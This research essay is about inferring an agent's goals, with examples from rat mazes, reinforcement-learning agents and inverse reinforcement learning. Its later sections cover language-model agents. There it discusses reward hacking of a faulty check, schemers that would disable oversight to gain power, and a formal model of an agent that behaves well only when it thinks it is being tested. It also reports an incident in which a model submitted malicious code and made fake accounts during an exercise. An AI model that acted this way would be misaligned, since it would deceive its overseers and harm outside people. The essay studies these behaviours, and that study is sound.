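Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1940s. A rat that reliably finds food in a maze may have learned where the food is or which way to turn. Edward Tolman and two colleagues compared these possibilities in 1946 by starting rats from opposite arms of a cross-shaped maze. One group always found food in the same place, while the other always had to make the same turn to reach it. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that all the rats in the place group achieved ten errorless trials in a row, but only three of the eight rats in the turning group did so within 72 trials.

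Tolman's experiment showed which rule rats learn more easily, but not which one they follow when both lead to the food. Later researchers tested this with a perturbation. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and finds food in the west arm, turning left each time. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. If the rat is heading for the place where it found food, it will turn right into the west arm, but if it has learned to turn left, it will enter the east arm. *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine* (Packard and McGaugh, 1996) used this design. According to Whyte, most of the untreated rats went to the place where they had found food after 28 training trials, but most repeated the turn they had learned after 56.

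However, the new starting point leaves another pair of explanations tied. A rat that heads for the old place goes west, and so does a rat that has simply learned to go west. Blodgett and two colleagues had raised this objection to Tolman's experiment in 1949. The experimenter can separate the two explanations by sliding the whole maze west until its east arm stands where the west arm used to be:

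| Change | Same place | Same direction | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the north arm | West arm | West arm | East arm |
| Slide the maze west | East arm | West arm | West arm |
| Do both | East arm | West arm | East arm |

None of these changes separates all three explanations, because the rat has only two arms to choose from, but any two together do. Whyte tested 33 rats in a water-filled maze, with a different change for each of four groups, and found that the rats relied on direction and turns more than on place. So some of the rats that earlier researchers classed as going to a place may have been going in a direction.

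### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists can also leave the apparatus alone and change how much an animal wants the reward. Adams and Dickinson used this method, called outcome devaluation, in a classic experiment published in 1981 to test whether rats press a lever to get food or out of habit.

*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes a typical procedure. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar water could drink it freely for 30 minutes on each of three days. The researchers then injected half of them with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill, and the other half with harmless saline. Later, they gave the rats the lever for ten minutes and counted their presses. A rat that presses to get sugar water should press less after learning to dislike it, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing. The researchers delivered no sugar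 water during this test, because an unpleasant taste after each press could have discouraged even habitual pressing.

If a rat keeps pressing, the injections may have failed to make it dislike the reward. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, the rats kept pressing but went less often to the tray where the reward arrived. So they had learned to dislike the reward, and were pressing out of habit.

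If a rat presses less, the cause could be the injection itself rather than a dislike of the reward. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* tested this by giving some rats the injection without pairing it with the drink. These rats pressed as much as before, so the injection alone did not reduce pressing.

### Telling a different goal from a loss of skill

An agent that fails to reach the coin may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be unable to get there. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which revealed nothing about its goal. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent skillfully followed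 it past the obstacles, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

The goal "follow the partner" predicts this behavior. But an agent that wanted to visit the spheres in the right order might also follow the partner if it believed that partners are always right. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could observe its penalties, so in principle it could have noticed the mistake. It may still have been unable to learn from them, because during training, following an expert had never led to a string of penalties.

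Researchers don't always separate goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that gets stuck when the researchers move its target or the lava around it, and presents this as goal misgeneralization. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, it looks more like a loss of skill.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares the probability of a run under two mixtures, one of agents that each seek a particular square and one of "devices" that react to whatever is directly in front of them. On a 20-by-20 grid, runs toward the target's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent. That probability was 7 percent for runs that wandered until they happened to join a memorized path. The researchers constructed these runs themselves instead of taking them from trained agents,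 and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler check. They measure how well an agent does in levels where the intended and proxy goals agree, and how well it achieves the proxy goal in levels where they differ. An agent that does well on both measures but fails at the intended goal is competent and is pursuing the proxy. In keys and chests, where the proxy is hard to define, they count the keys the agent is carrying. The mazes where the goals differ have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys has collected more than it can use.

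The second part of this check works only if the observer has thought of the proxy. An agent that skillfully pursues an unlisted goal may score badly on both the intended goal and the listed proxy, and so look incompetent. If the observer then discards its runs as failures of skill, they also discard the evidence that the list is missing a goal.

### What the agent notices

An agent may not detect a change that is obvious to a person. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. They concluded that the agent usually followed color rather than shape.

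Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent in this test saw a shrunken version of the screen in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If these disappearances are independent, an agent that liked both objects equally would still choose the gem about 65 percent of the time. It would see only the gem in 40 percent of the mazes and choose it in all of them, and it would choose the gem in half of the 50 percent where it saw both objects or neither.

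Poor visibility alone doesn't explain the 89 percent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to be equally visible to the agent and removed the dead ends, where one object could block the way to the other. Their agents still tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line.

Rats can miss a change too. Whyte describes a 2003 experiment in which rats had great difficulty finding food in a fixed place when the experimenters slid the maze sideways between trials. They learned much faster when the experimenters rotated the maze instead. The room probably looked much the same from both positions after a slide, so the rats may not have noticed the move. A rat that turns the wrong way after such a move may still be trying to reach the old place.

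### When the agent changes

A perturbation reveals the goal an agent had in training only if that goal hasn't changed. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reports that rats rely more on learned turns after stresses such as physical restraint or exposure to a predator's smell. A test that frightens a rat could therefore make it repeat a left turn it learned in training, even if it would normally go to the place where it found food.

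The amount of training matters too, as the shift between 28 and 56 trials showed. Asem and Holland found a shift in the opposite direction in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, where rats in a water maze relied first on turns and later on places. After a decade of conflicting results, the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that a rat "will use all relevant cues" (quoted in Goodman). A test result therefore applies to a particular animal at a particular stage of training.

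The same caution applies to artificial agents that keep learning. Shah and colleagues describe one that earned rewards for cutting down trees. It first learned to cut down nearly all of them, which left it with almost no reward for a long time, and later learned to leave enough standing for the forest to regrow. An observer could have inferred a different goal at each stage. The coin experiments by Langosco and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the main agents were not trained on moved coins.

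Agents with the same training may also differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Only one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An observer who tested 100 of the 512 agents would have had about an 80 percent chance of missing it.

Earlier training can also affect what an agent values. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents to seek one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even if the second object didn't share them. An observer who lists only the features that coincided in the latest stage of training may therefore leave out a feature the agent still values.

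### Choosing a winner and refuting every candidate

A perturbation can reveal a missing goal only if every candidate fails to predict the result. That can't happen in a test with two possible outcomes if each outcome matches a different candidate's prediction and the agent reliably picks one of them. For example, a reliable choice between the red line and the yellow gem had to fit either "lines" or "yellow objects."

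The observer can make the test more informative by allowing other outcomes, such as ignoring both objects, or by predicting exact rates. In the coin rates reported by Armstrong and colleagues, the trained agent's 59.13 percent is much closer to the simple program's 55.50 percent than to the coin-seeking agent's 71.70 percent, so "go right" is the better fit. But over 50,000 levels, 59.13 percent is about 16 standard errors above 55.50 percent. If the observer used the simple program's rate as the prediction of "go right", both candidates would fail and trigger the misfit alarm. The mismatch with "go right" is probably due to the program's lack of skill rather than a missing goal, so the observer should repeat the comparison with an invisible coin before adding goals to the list.

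A result between two predictions can also mean that both candidates are wrong. In the monster game, Shah and colleagues considered two extremes, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only while monsters are present". The agents trained on short episodes did something in between. An observer who listed only the two extremes would have had to choose a goal that predicted the number of shields badly.

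A wrong explanation is less likely to fit the results of many different tests. Brown and Young tested 108 agents, each in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed that the agent's choice between two objects depended on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. The predictions could have failed, since no set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never seen together. Shape usually mattered more to them than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found in their maze.

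Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a feature that was neither color nor shape as people usually understand them. A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, in three channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking at only one channel. If it relies on green, it can't easily see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. But it can see both a green line and a yellow gem, and the line has the familiar shape:

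| Choice | "Yellow objects" | "Lines" | Line in the green channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Gem | Line | Gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem | Line | Line |

Most of the 100 agents in this experiment preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred the green line to the gem. If an agent made both choices, "lines" doesn't explain the first and "yellow objects" doesn't explain the second. That would show that a goal was missing from the candidates, even if nobody had thought of color channels. If the red line had been the only test, "yellow objects" would have seemed to fit.

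The color channel may not be the whole explanation either. In a later test on black backgrounds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained only 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to look for lines after all.

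## How far chosen and random environments can expose an unlisted goal

An experimenter has to suspect that the coin matters before she can learn something by moving it. She doesn't need such suspicions if she has enough control over the environment. Amin and Singh describe a method that recovers an agent's reward function without any list of candidate goals. It requires an agent that acts optimally in every environment and an experimenter who can set the transition function at will.

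### Measuring rewards with gambles

The experimenter first looks for the state the agent values most. She pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay where it is or switch to the other state in its pair. An agent that stays in state s instead of switching to s′ must value s at least as much as s′. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each new environment halves the number of states that could be the best. A similar procedure finds the worst state.

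She then gives the worst state a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, and measures the other states with gambles between the two. In each remaining state, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. It cannot leave afterwards, so it should gamble if p is greater than the reward for staying. A state with a reward of 0.3 produces these choices:

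| Chance of the best state | The agent's choice | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 25% | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 37.5% | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Because p can differ between states, one environment halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. With 100 states, it takes seven environments to find the best state and seven more to find the worst. Six more, using gambles, are enough to measure all the other rewards to within 0.01, for a total of 20. Measuring the rewards of d states to within ε takes O(log(d/ε)) environments, so doubling the number of states adds only a couple more.

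The method works for any reward function that isn't constant. Suppose the states of a platform game record whether the character is touching the coin, the wall or both. If the agent's goal is to touch the wall, the states in which it does so would rank highest, even if nobody had thought of that goal.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) simplifies the search by changing rewards instead of transitions. In its environment, the agent can stay in its current state or move to a reference state worth 0. The experimenter adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and looks for the amount at which the agent changes its choice. An agent that stays despite a penalty of 0.29 but leaves at 0.31 values the state at about 0.3. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven rounds are enough to measure every state's reward to within 0.01, no matter how many states there are.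 However, the method requires the agent to add the full bonus or penalty to its own reward.

### Choosing among the mazes one can build

Experimenters rarely have this much control. Someone who can only put up walls in a maze cannot make a single step lead from one corner to the opposite one. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. It keeps track of every reward function that fits the behavior so far, then picks the maze that would rule out the largest share of them even if the agent's behavior there were as uninformative as possible.

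The greedy method provably works nearly as well as the best possible strategy, because a maze never rules out more reward functions after other mazes than it would have before them. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain result with five mazes, the greedy method needs about 23 to fall short of that result by no more than 1 percent of the reward functions considered at the start.

They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10 points, five squares were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. The error was the largest mistake about any square, averaged over 20 simulations:

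| Mazes | Error |
|---|---|
| The best single maze | More than 5 |
| 25 random mazes | 0.97 |
| 16 greedily chosen mazes | 0.97 |
| 25 greedily chosen mazes | 0.27 |

An estimate that got the 10-point square right but missed a 1-point square would have an error of 1. So we would expect an error of about 0.97 if random mazes revealed the agent's main goal but missed some of its minor ones. The random mazes also seemed to stop helping after a while. Amin and Singh suggest that the observer may by then have learned everything typical random mazes can reveal.

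In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), a simulated expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava, while an observer who doesn't know where the goals and lava are moves the obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert always visits the same goal, so more demonstrations don't reveal the other two. Random obstacle layouts also failed to reveal all three goals, and some made the maze unsolvable. Three well-chosen mazes, with two demonstrations in each, revealed all three goals and most of the lava.

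The method picks the maze in which the observer loses the most reward by not knowing the goal. Suppose she thinks the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In a maze where one route leads past both places, she loses little by not knowing. In a maze that forces a choice between them, she loses about half the reward on average, so the method picks that maze.

Choosing environments this way didn't help in every task. Kleine Buening and colleagues also ran the method on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, then trained new agents on the inferred rewards and tested them in unfamiliar environments. They scored the agents on a scale where random behavior gets 0 and the expert gets 100. Chosen environments led to scores of 71 in the maze and 69 with a swimming robot, compared with 53 for random environments in both tasks. With the other two robots, random environments led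 to slightly higher scores, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

Sometimes the observer can't choose the environments. Amin and colleagues consider a helper that acts for a person in a series of tasks set by someone else. Whenever the helper's plan is worse than the person's own by more than a tolerated loss ε, the person demonstrates what she would have done. If her reward depends on d quantities, the helper can make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes. Each mistake shrinks the region of rewards that the helper still considers possible, by at least 4 percent of its volume when there are ten quantities.

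This bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. A helper that has seen a million levels with the coin at the wall may have made no mistakes since the first few and still go to the wrong place when the coin moves.

### Checking one goal in two environments

Checking a candidate goal takes less work than finding a goal from scratch. Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough for this check, however many states there are. They again use gambles between the best and worst states, with odds slightly below and slightly above the value the candidate assigns to each state.

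Suppose a state is worth 0.3 under the candidate goal and the observer accepts a margin of 0.05. In one environment, the gamble offers a 25 percent chance of the best state, so an agent with the candidate goal should stay. In the other, the chance is 35 percent, so the agent should gamble. An agent that chooses correctly in every state of both environments must assign each state a value within 0.05 of its value under the candidate goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at most 1 of a possible 10 points under the candidate goal in any environment with the same states.

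The test is a misfit alarm for a single candidate. Any agent whose reward function lies outside the margin makes a wrong choice somewhere in the test, even if nobody has ever described its goal. The only exception is an agent indifferent between all states, which might pass by accident. An observer with c candidates can build a pair of environments for each, 2c in total, and sound the alarm if the agent fails every pair. This guarantee is much stronger than any alarm could give in the CoinRun training levels.

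But Brown and colleagues also prove that no finite number of sampled actions can show that an arbitrary agent is perfectly aligned with a goal. Their proof uses a robot that acts at random. If half of its available actions are correct, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a ten-question test, and a longer test lowers that chance but never to zero. A robot that errs once in a thousand actions passes a hundred-question test about 90 percent of the time.

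The two results make different assumptions about the agent. The two-environment test assumes a rational agent, whose choices all follow from one reward function, so its choices between gambles also predict what it will do in a maze. If the agent can follow any policy, its behavior in one state implies nothing about its behavior in another. The two-environment test also requires the observer to know the agent's complete policy, while the impossibility result concerns an observer who sees only a sample of actions.

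When a tester can only ask for single actions, Brown and colleagues use heuristics, such as asking about states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. In small grids, asking for the agent's action at every step of a few informative routes was almost always accurate. In a driving simulator, they also asked agents which of two trajectories they preferred. When a simulated person supplied the values, one test of six questions classified every agent correctly. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72 percent accurate.

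### How different two environments have to be

Cao and colleagues' result, that two environments can identify a noisy agent's reward function, holds only if the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple way to check whether they do. With S states, there are 2S unknowns, S from each environment, and the two environments must imply the same reward for every action in every state. The added constant always leaves one unknown free. The reward is identifiable when no other unknown is free:

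rank [ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ] = 2S − 1, with one block of rows for each action a

T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and I is the identity matrix.

Fairly similar environments can meet this condition. Two environments on a grid of 100 squares met it when a move went to a random neighboring square 40 percent of the time in one and 20 percent of the time in the other. Pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions met it in all 100 attempts.

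These random environments did much better than the random mazes of Amin and Singh, partly because the observer sees more. A perfect agent reveals only which action is best, while a noisy agent's exact action probabilities also reveal how much better that action is than the others. The rank condition assumes that the observer knows these probabilities, but in practice she would have to estimate them from many runs.

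Some preferences remain hidden however many environments the observer tries. An exogenous variable, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A sailor may love sunshine, but if the same weather follows whatever she does, that preference never affects her choices. The paper proves that an observer can never fully identify the reward in an environment with such a variable.

This gap is harmless as long as the agent can't control the variable. The researchers showed this on a grid with wind from various directions. After the observer had seen the agent under four different wind patterns, she learned nothing new about its reward from further patterns. The reward she inferred was still wrong, but it led to the right policy under a new wind pattern. That reward could fail where the agent can influence the variable, for instance if the sailor could move to a sunnier coast.

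### What these results require of the agent

The binary search works only if the agent never chooses wrongly. An agent that picks the worse option 5 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of making at least one wrong choice in the six gambles about a given state. A wrong choice sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later choices cannot correct the error. With 98 states to measure, some of the results will almost certainly be wrong unless the experimenter repeats each gamble.

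Observing a whole policy also takes many runs, because each run reveals only the choice in the state where it starts. The example with 100 states uses only 20 environments but needs 786 runs: 99 comparisons to find the best state, 99 to find the worst, and six gambles in each of the other 98 states. It is easy to run a computer program that many times but hard to test a rat that often.

The agent must also understand each new environment. The gambles measure its reward only if it knows the odds and plans accordingly. An agent trained on CoinRun has learned to run and jump under one set of physics. If the observer turned each jump into a lottery, the agent would probably keep jumping, and she would mistake a habit for a preference. She could train the agent in the new environment first, but that training might change its goal, and all of these methods assume that the goal stays the same across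 environments.

### From missing goals to missing variables

Amin and Singh consider every reward function over their states, but a goal can still be missing because the observer has to decide what counts as a state. Suppose she describes a maze by the mouse's position alone, and the mouse wants to be near a lamp that always stands on the same square. The binary search will correctly find that the mouse values this square most, and the resulting prediction will hold in every maze until someone moves the lamp. No reward function over positions can express the goal of being near the lamp, because her description leaves the lamp out.

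Inconsistent behavior can sometimes expose a missing variable. If the lamp moved between runs, the mouse would go to different squares in situations that looked the same to the observer. She gets no such clue if the lamp stays put throughout the experiment, because the mouse then looks consistent.

Restricting the reward to a few known features makes it easier to identify, but also increases the danger of missing a goal outside those features. In one experiment in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts*, a simulated firm makes investment decisions while its productivity changes independently of those decisions. The firm's behavior alone doesn't identify its reward. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment makes it identifiable, but only because this assumption rules out in advance that the firm cares about anything else.

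Brown and colleagues call shared features their "biggest assumption", although their two-environment test needs only shared states. They argue in its defense that the features can be very complex, and that robots can now detect when their existing features don't explain what a person does, as in Bobu and colleagues' work on robot arms. But that method works by detecting misfit, so it can support the assumption only where the missing feature has already caused a visible misfit.

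### Counting the environments

A small example shows how many environments it takes to separate features, and how much harder it is to expose a feature that nobody listed. Suppose cheese, a dish, a lamp and a bell always stood together while a mouse was learning a maze. The mouse reliably goes to one of them, and the tester can put each on the left or the right. Two mazes are enough to tell the four apart:

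| Feature | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Left | Left |
| Dish | Left | Right |
| Lamp | Right | Left |
| Bell | Right | Right |

Every feature has its own pattern of choices, so the mouse's two choices identify which feature it follows. With m mazes there are 2ᵐ possible patterns, so separating k features takes log₂ k mazes, rounded up. Five mazes can separate 20 features, and ten can separate 1,000.

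But suppose the mouse is looking for a warm floor tile that the tester doesn't know about. Wherever the tile is, one of the four listed features will be on the same side as the tile in both mazes. The mouse's behavior will therefore fit that feature perfectly, and the tester will see no misfit. A design that distinguishes the listed features with the fewest mazes assigns them every possible pattern of sides, so no pattern is left that could reveal an unlisted goal.

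More mazes solve this problem if the placements are random. Suppose the warm tile is equally likely to be on either side of each maze, independently of everything else. The chance that it matches a particular candidate feature in all m mazes is 1/2ᵐ. With c candidates, the chance that it matches at least one of them in every maze is at most c/2ᵐ. For four candidates and ten mazes, the chance that any candidate explains all ten choices is therefore at most 4/1,024, or about 0.4 percent.

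If the tester flips a coin to place each listed feature, the same limit holds for a tile that never moves, because each feature still has only an even chance of being on the tile's side. So she doesn't have to move the tile or even know that it exists. Random placement exposes any unlisted feature whose position doesn't depend on the coin flips.

Placing the same objects in new environments, whether chosen or random, cannot expose an unlisted goal that always accompanies a listed one. If a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes is following the smell, testing it in more mazes won't show this, because the smell goes wherever the cheese goes. A coin's color and sound likewise go wherever the coin goes. To separate such a pair, the tester has to change the object itself, which requires some idea of what features it has.

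Features can also appear together most of the time but not always. If the smell drifts away from the cheese in one maze out of a hundred, and is then equally likely to end up on either side, the smell and the cheese are on opposite sides in only 0.5 percent of mazes. By the 3/n rule, the tester needs about 600 mazes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one where this happens.

### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

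When levels that distinguish the goals are rare, a program can search for them rather than rely on chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this during training. They first tested ordinary training in which only a small share of levels distinguished the goals. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. The keys-and-chests task had a similar threshold. In a third task, where the cheese is usually on a dish, about 1 percent was enough, closer to the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun.

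A second program, the adversary, can choose the training levels instead. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return for the intended goal and the agent's actual return. For example, regret is high on a level where the agent heads for the corner while the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary stores that level and reuses it for training until the agent improves. In theory, if training brings the agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent also comes within ε of the best return on any other mix of the same levels.

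The adversary can use the intended goal alone to find levels that expose a proxy goal nobody has listed, such as reaching the corner. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward for the intended goal is reliable in those unusual levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there.

In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of the adversary prevented the problem when 1 percent of the generated levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version could also edit stored levels and calculate the best possible return exactly. It worked well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

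The adversary's success depends on which levels it can reach. The simplest version can only store levels the generator has already produced. In the main experiments, the more advanced version could move walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so it couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers also let it move the cheese, the adversary prevented the problem even though the generator never produced a distinguishing level. Someone still had to make the cheese movable, but they didn't have to know that this would matter.

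The adversary also needs a good estimate of the best possible return. One version used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. This estimate was too low for keys and chests levels with ten keys and three chests, because an agent rarely does very well in them by luck. The agent therefore seemed to have little left to gain, so the adversary neglected those levels, and the version that could edit levels did worse than ordinary training.

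### Searching for misfit instead of regret

An observer who wants to know whether a finished agent has an unlisted goal could borrow this kind of search. She has no intended goal to measure regret against, only a candidate set. She could therefore look for the environment E in which even the best candidate g predicts the agent's behavior badly:

choose E to maximize the smallest misfit(g, E) over all candidates g

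One possible measure of misfit is how much less probable the agent's runs in E are under candidate g than runs simulated from g. A single candidate should also have to explain all the environments together, as with the lamp and the two mazes.

Misfit can reveal goals that regret misses. A mouse that eats the cheese in a corridor and then continues to the corner has zero regret under the goal "eat the cheese", but that goal doesn't explain why it kept going. High regret may only mean that a mouse is clumsy, and misfit can be high for the same reason if the noise model doesn't account for the clumsiness.

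Searching also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the observer tries 500 environments, and in each there is a 1 percent chance that an agent with a listed goal looks like a misfit. The chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99 percent. She should use the search only to pick an environment, then run the agent there again and base the alarm on the new runs alone. That brings the false-alarm rate back to 1 percent. She should also stop the agent from learning while she tests it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues want the agent to change when it meets a revealing level, but if the observer lets it change, it may lose the goal she is trying to detect.

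Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments without knowing the agent's goal, but they look for ones where the goals they already consider plausible call for different behavior. Once all of those goals call for the same policy in every environment, the expected regret is zero and the method has no basis for choosing between environments. If the observer's prior beliefs exclude the true goal, the search can then end with a wrong answer.

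The difference matters for the agent whose goal is to reach the wall. Suppose the observer's candidates are "reach the coin" and "go right". A search for disagreement between them puts the coin halfway along the level. The agent runs past it, which rules out "reach the coin", and the search stops because only one candidate is left. A search for misfit would keep looking for a level where "go right" also fails to predict what the agent does, such as one with the wall in the middle. If the level editor can't change the wall, the search won't find such a level, however long it runs.

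## Language-model agents whose motives agree wherever they are tested

Training can leave a language model's goal as ambiguous as that of an agent in a platform game. Suppose a coding agent earns a point for each automated check its program passes, and one of the ten checks mistakenly expects a wrong answer. An agent that wants to write correct code scores nine. It could score ten by adding a line that returns the wrong answer only for that check, so training favors any motive that leads it to add the line.

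### Three motives that training favors equally

The behavioral selection model is meant to predict which motives an AI system will have after training. It describes the system in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that affect its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that contributed to highly rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence through the behavior it causes.

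The model arranges causes and effects in a chain. The coding agent's actions determine how many checks its program passes, which determines its reward. The reward determines which patterns still have influence in deployment, when people put the agent to real use. Influence in deployment can in turn lead to long-term power. Agents with quite different motives can therefore choose the same actions during training:

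- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something it can get only after deployment, such as long-term power, and earns high scores to get there.
- A patchwork has many narrower motives, such as passing checks and pleasing users, each of which happened to go along with reward.

All three add the line that exploits the faulty check. An agent with the motive its developers intended does not add it, so training selects against that motive whenever the reward contains a mistake.

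The model's author expects these agents to behave differently in deployment. A reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever earns reward locally, which gives developers some control over it. A schemer would try to gain power, for example by disabling oversight or influencing how developers train later models, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A patchwork is hardest to predict. It might behave much as it did in training, act incoherently in unfamiliar situations, or include a motive for seizing power.

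A tester could separate some of these agents with what the author calls an honest test, a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful:

| Agent | Faulty check in training | Honest test | Chance of power it believes is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Games the check | Accepts | Depends on the reward |
| Schemer | Games the check | Refuses, to protect its cover | Takes it |
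| Patchwork | Games the check | Depends on its motives | Depends on its motives |
| Intended goal | Writes correct code | Refuses | Refuses |

A schemer that refuses the offer looks just like an agent with the intended goal. A chance to gain power would distinguish the two, but only if the schemer believed the chance was real.

Developers also test models before release and change the training if they dislike the results. The author points out that this selects for models with the intended motives, but also for schemers skilled enough to pass the tests. A held-out environment loses some of its value even if no model trains in it, because developers keep the models that do well there.

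### Reflection, priors and other objections

Critics of the model objected that it leaves out reflection. An AI system that thinks about its own motives may revise them and end up with motives that training did not select. The author agreed that reflection could be the main influence on AI motives, and compared this to how much of human motivation comes from culture rather than natural selection. Because of reflection, an observer may be wrong to assume that an agent keeps the same goal from one environment to the next.

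Another objection was that early dangerous systems will be far from optimal, so it may be more useful to study which motives were likely before selection. The author also gives these priors a large role, and notes that many current models probably finish training without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward, which means training cannot reinforce those tricks.

Priors matter most when several motives explain the training record equally well, but arguments about priors conflict. One argument favors schemers because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. Another is that a reward-seeker needs fewer steps of reasoning than a schemer to reach the same action, and a patchwork of habits needs fewer still, so training that favors speed would favor both over schemers. One critic replied to the first argument that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which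 ones neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because the number of goals people can describe doesn't determine how likely training is to produce any of them.

Another criticism was that any of the three kinds of motive could lead to good or bad behavior in deployment, so developers should care most about whether a model acts the same way there as in training. The author answered that schemers are far more dangerous than the rest. Consistency is also hardest to check in a schemer, since it has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking.

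### An agent that behaves differently in tests

The hard case is an agent whose behavior depends on whether it believes someone is testing it. Let x be everything the agent has seen so far, and let q(x) be the probability it assigns to being in a test. The agent switches between two policies at a threshold τ:

π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) if q(x) ≥ τ

π(a | x) = π₁(a | x) if q(x) < τ

The intended goal predicts the policy π₀, and the agent's own goal predicts π₁. An environment can distinguish this agent from one with the intended goal only if the agent can reach a situation in which q(x) is below τ and the two policies differ. If the agent recognizes a held-out environment as a test throughout, it behaves there just as an agent with the intended goal would, so an alarm based on that behavior cannot detect it, however unfamiliar the environment is.

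The agent can behave this way without a built-in rule. Suppose it gains G by acting on its own goal in real use but loses L by doing so in a test, where developers would notice and retrain it. If the agent assigns probability q to being in a test, acting is worthwhile when (1 − q)G > qL, or q < G/(G + L). If L is 99 times G, the agent acts on its goal only when it is more than 99 percent sure that the situation is real.

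Such a cautious agent also holds back in real use if it can't tell real use from a test. Suppose one situation in ten is a test and nothing distinguishes the tests from real use. The agent then puts the chance of a test at 10 percent everywhere and never acts on its own goal. To lower that estimate below 1 percent, it needs clues that are more than 11 times as likely in real use as in a test. Realistic tests can therefore make this agent safer even if they never reveal its goal.

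If the agent fails to recognize some tests, those tests work like the rare levels that distinguish between candidate goals. The fewer tests it fails to recognize, the more tests it takes for an alarm to catch it.

### How often models recognize tests

Some of the most detailed measurements of test recognition come from an investigation of an attack by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case,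 it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody came to harm.

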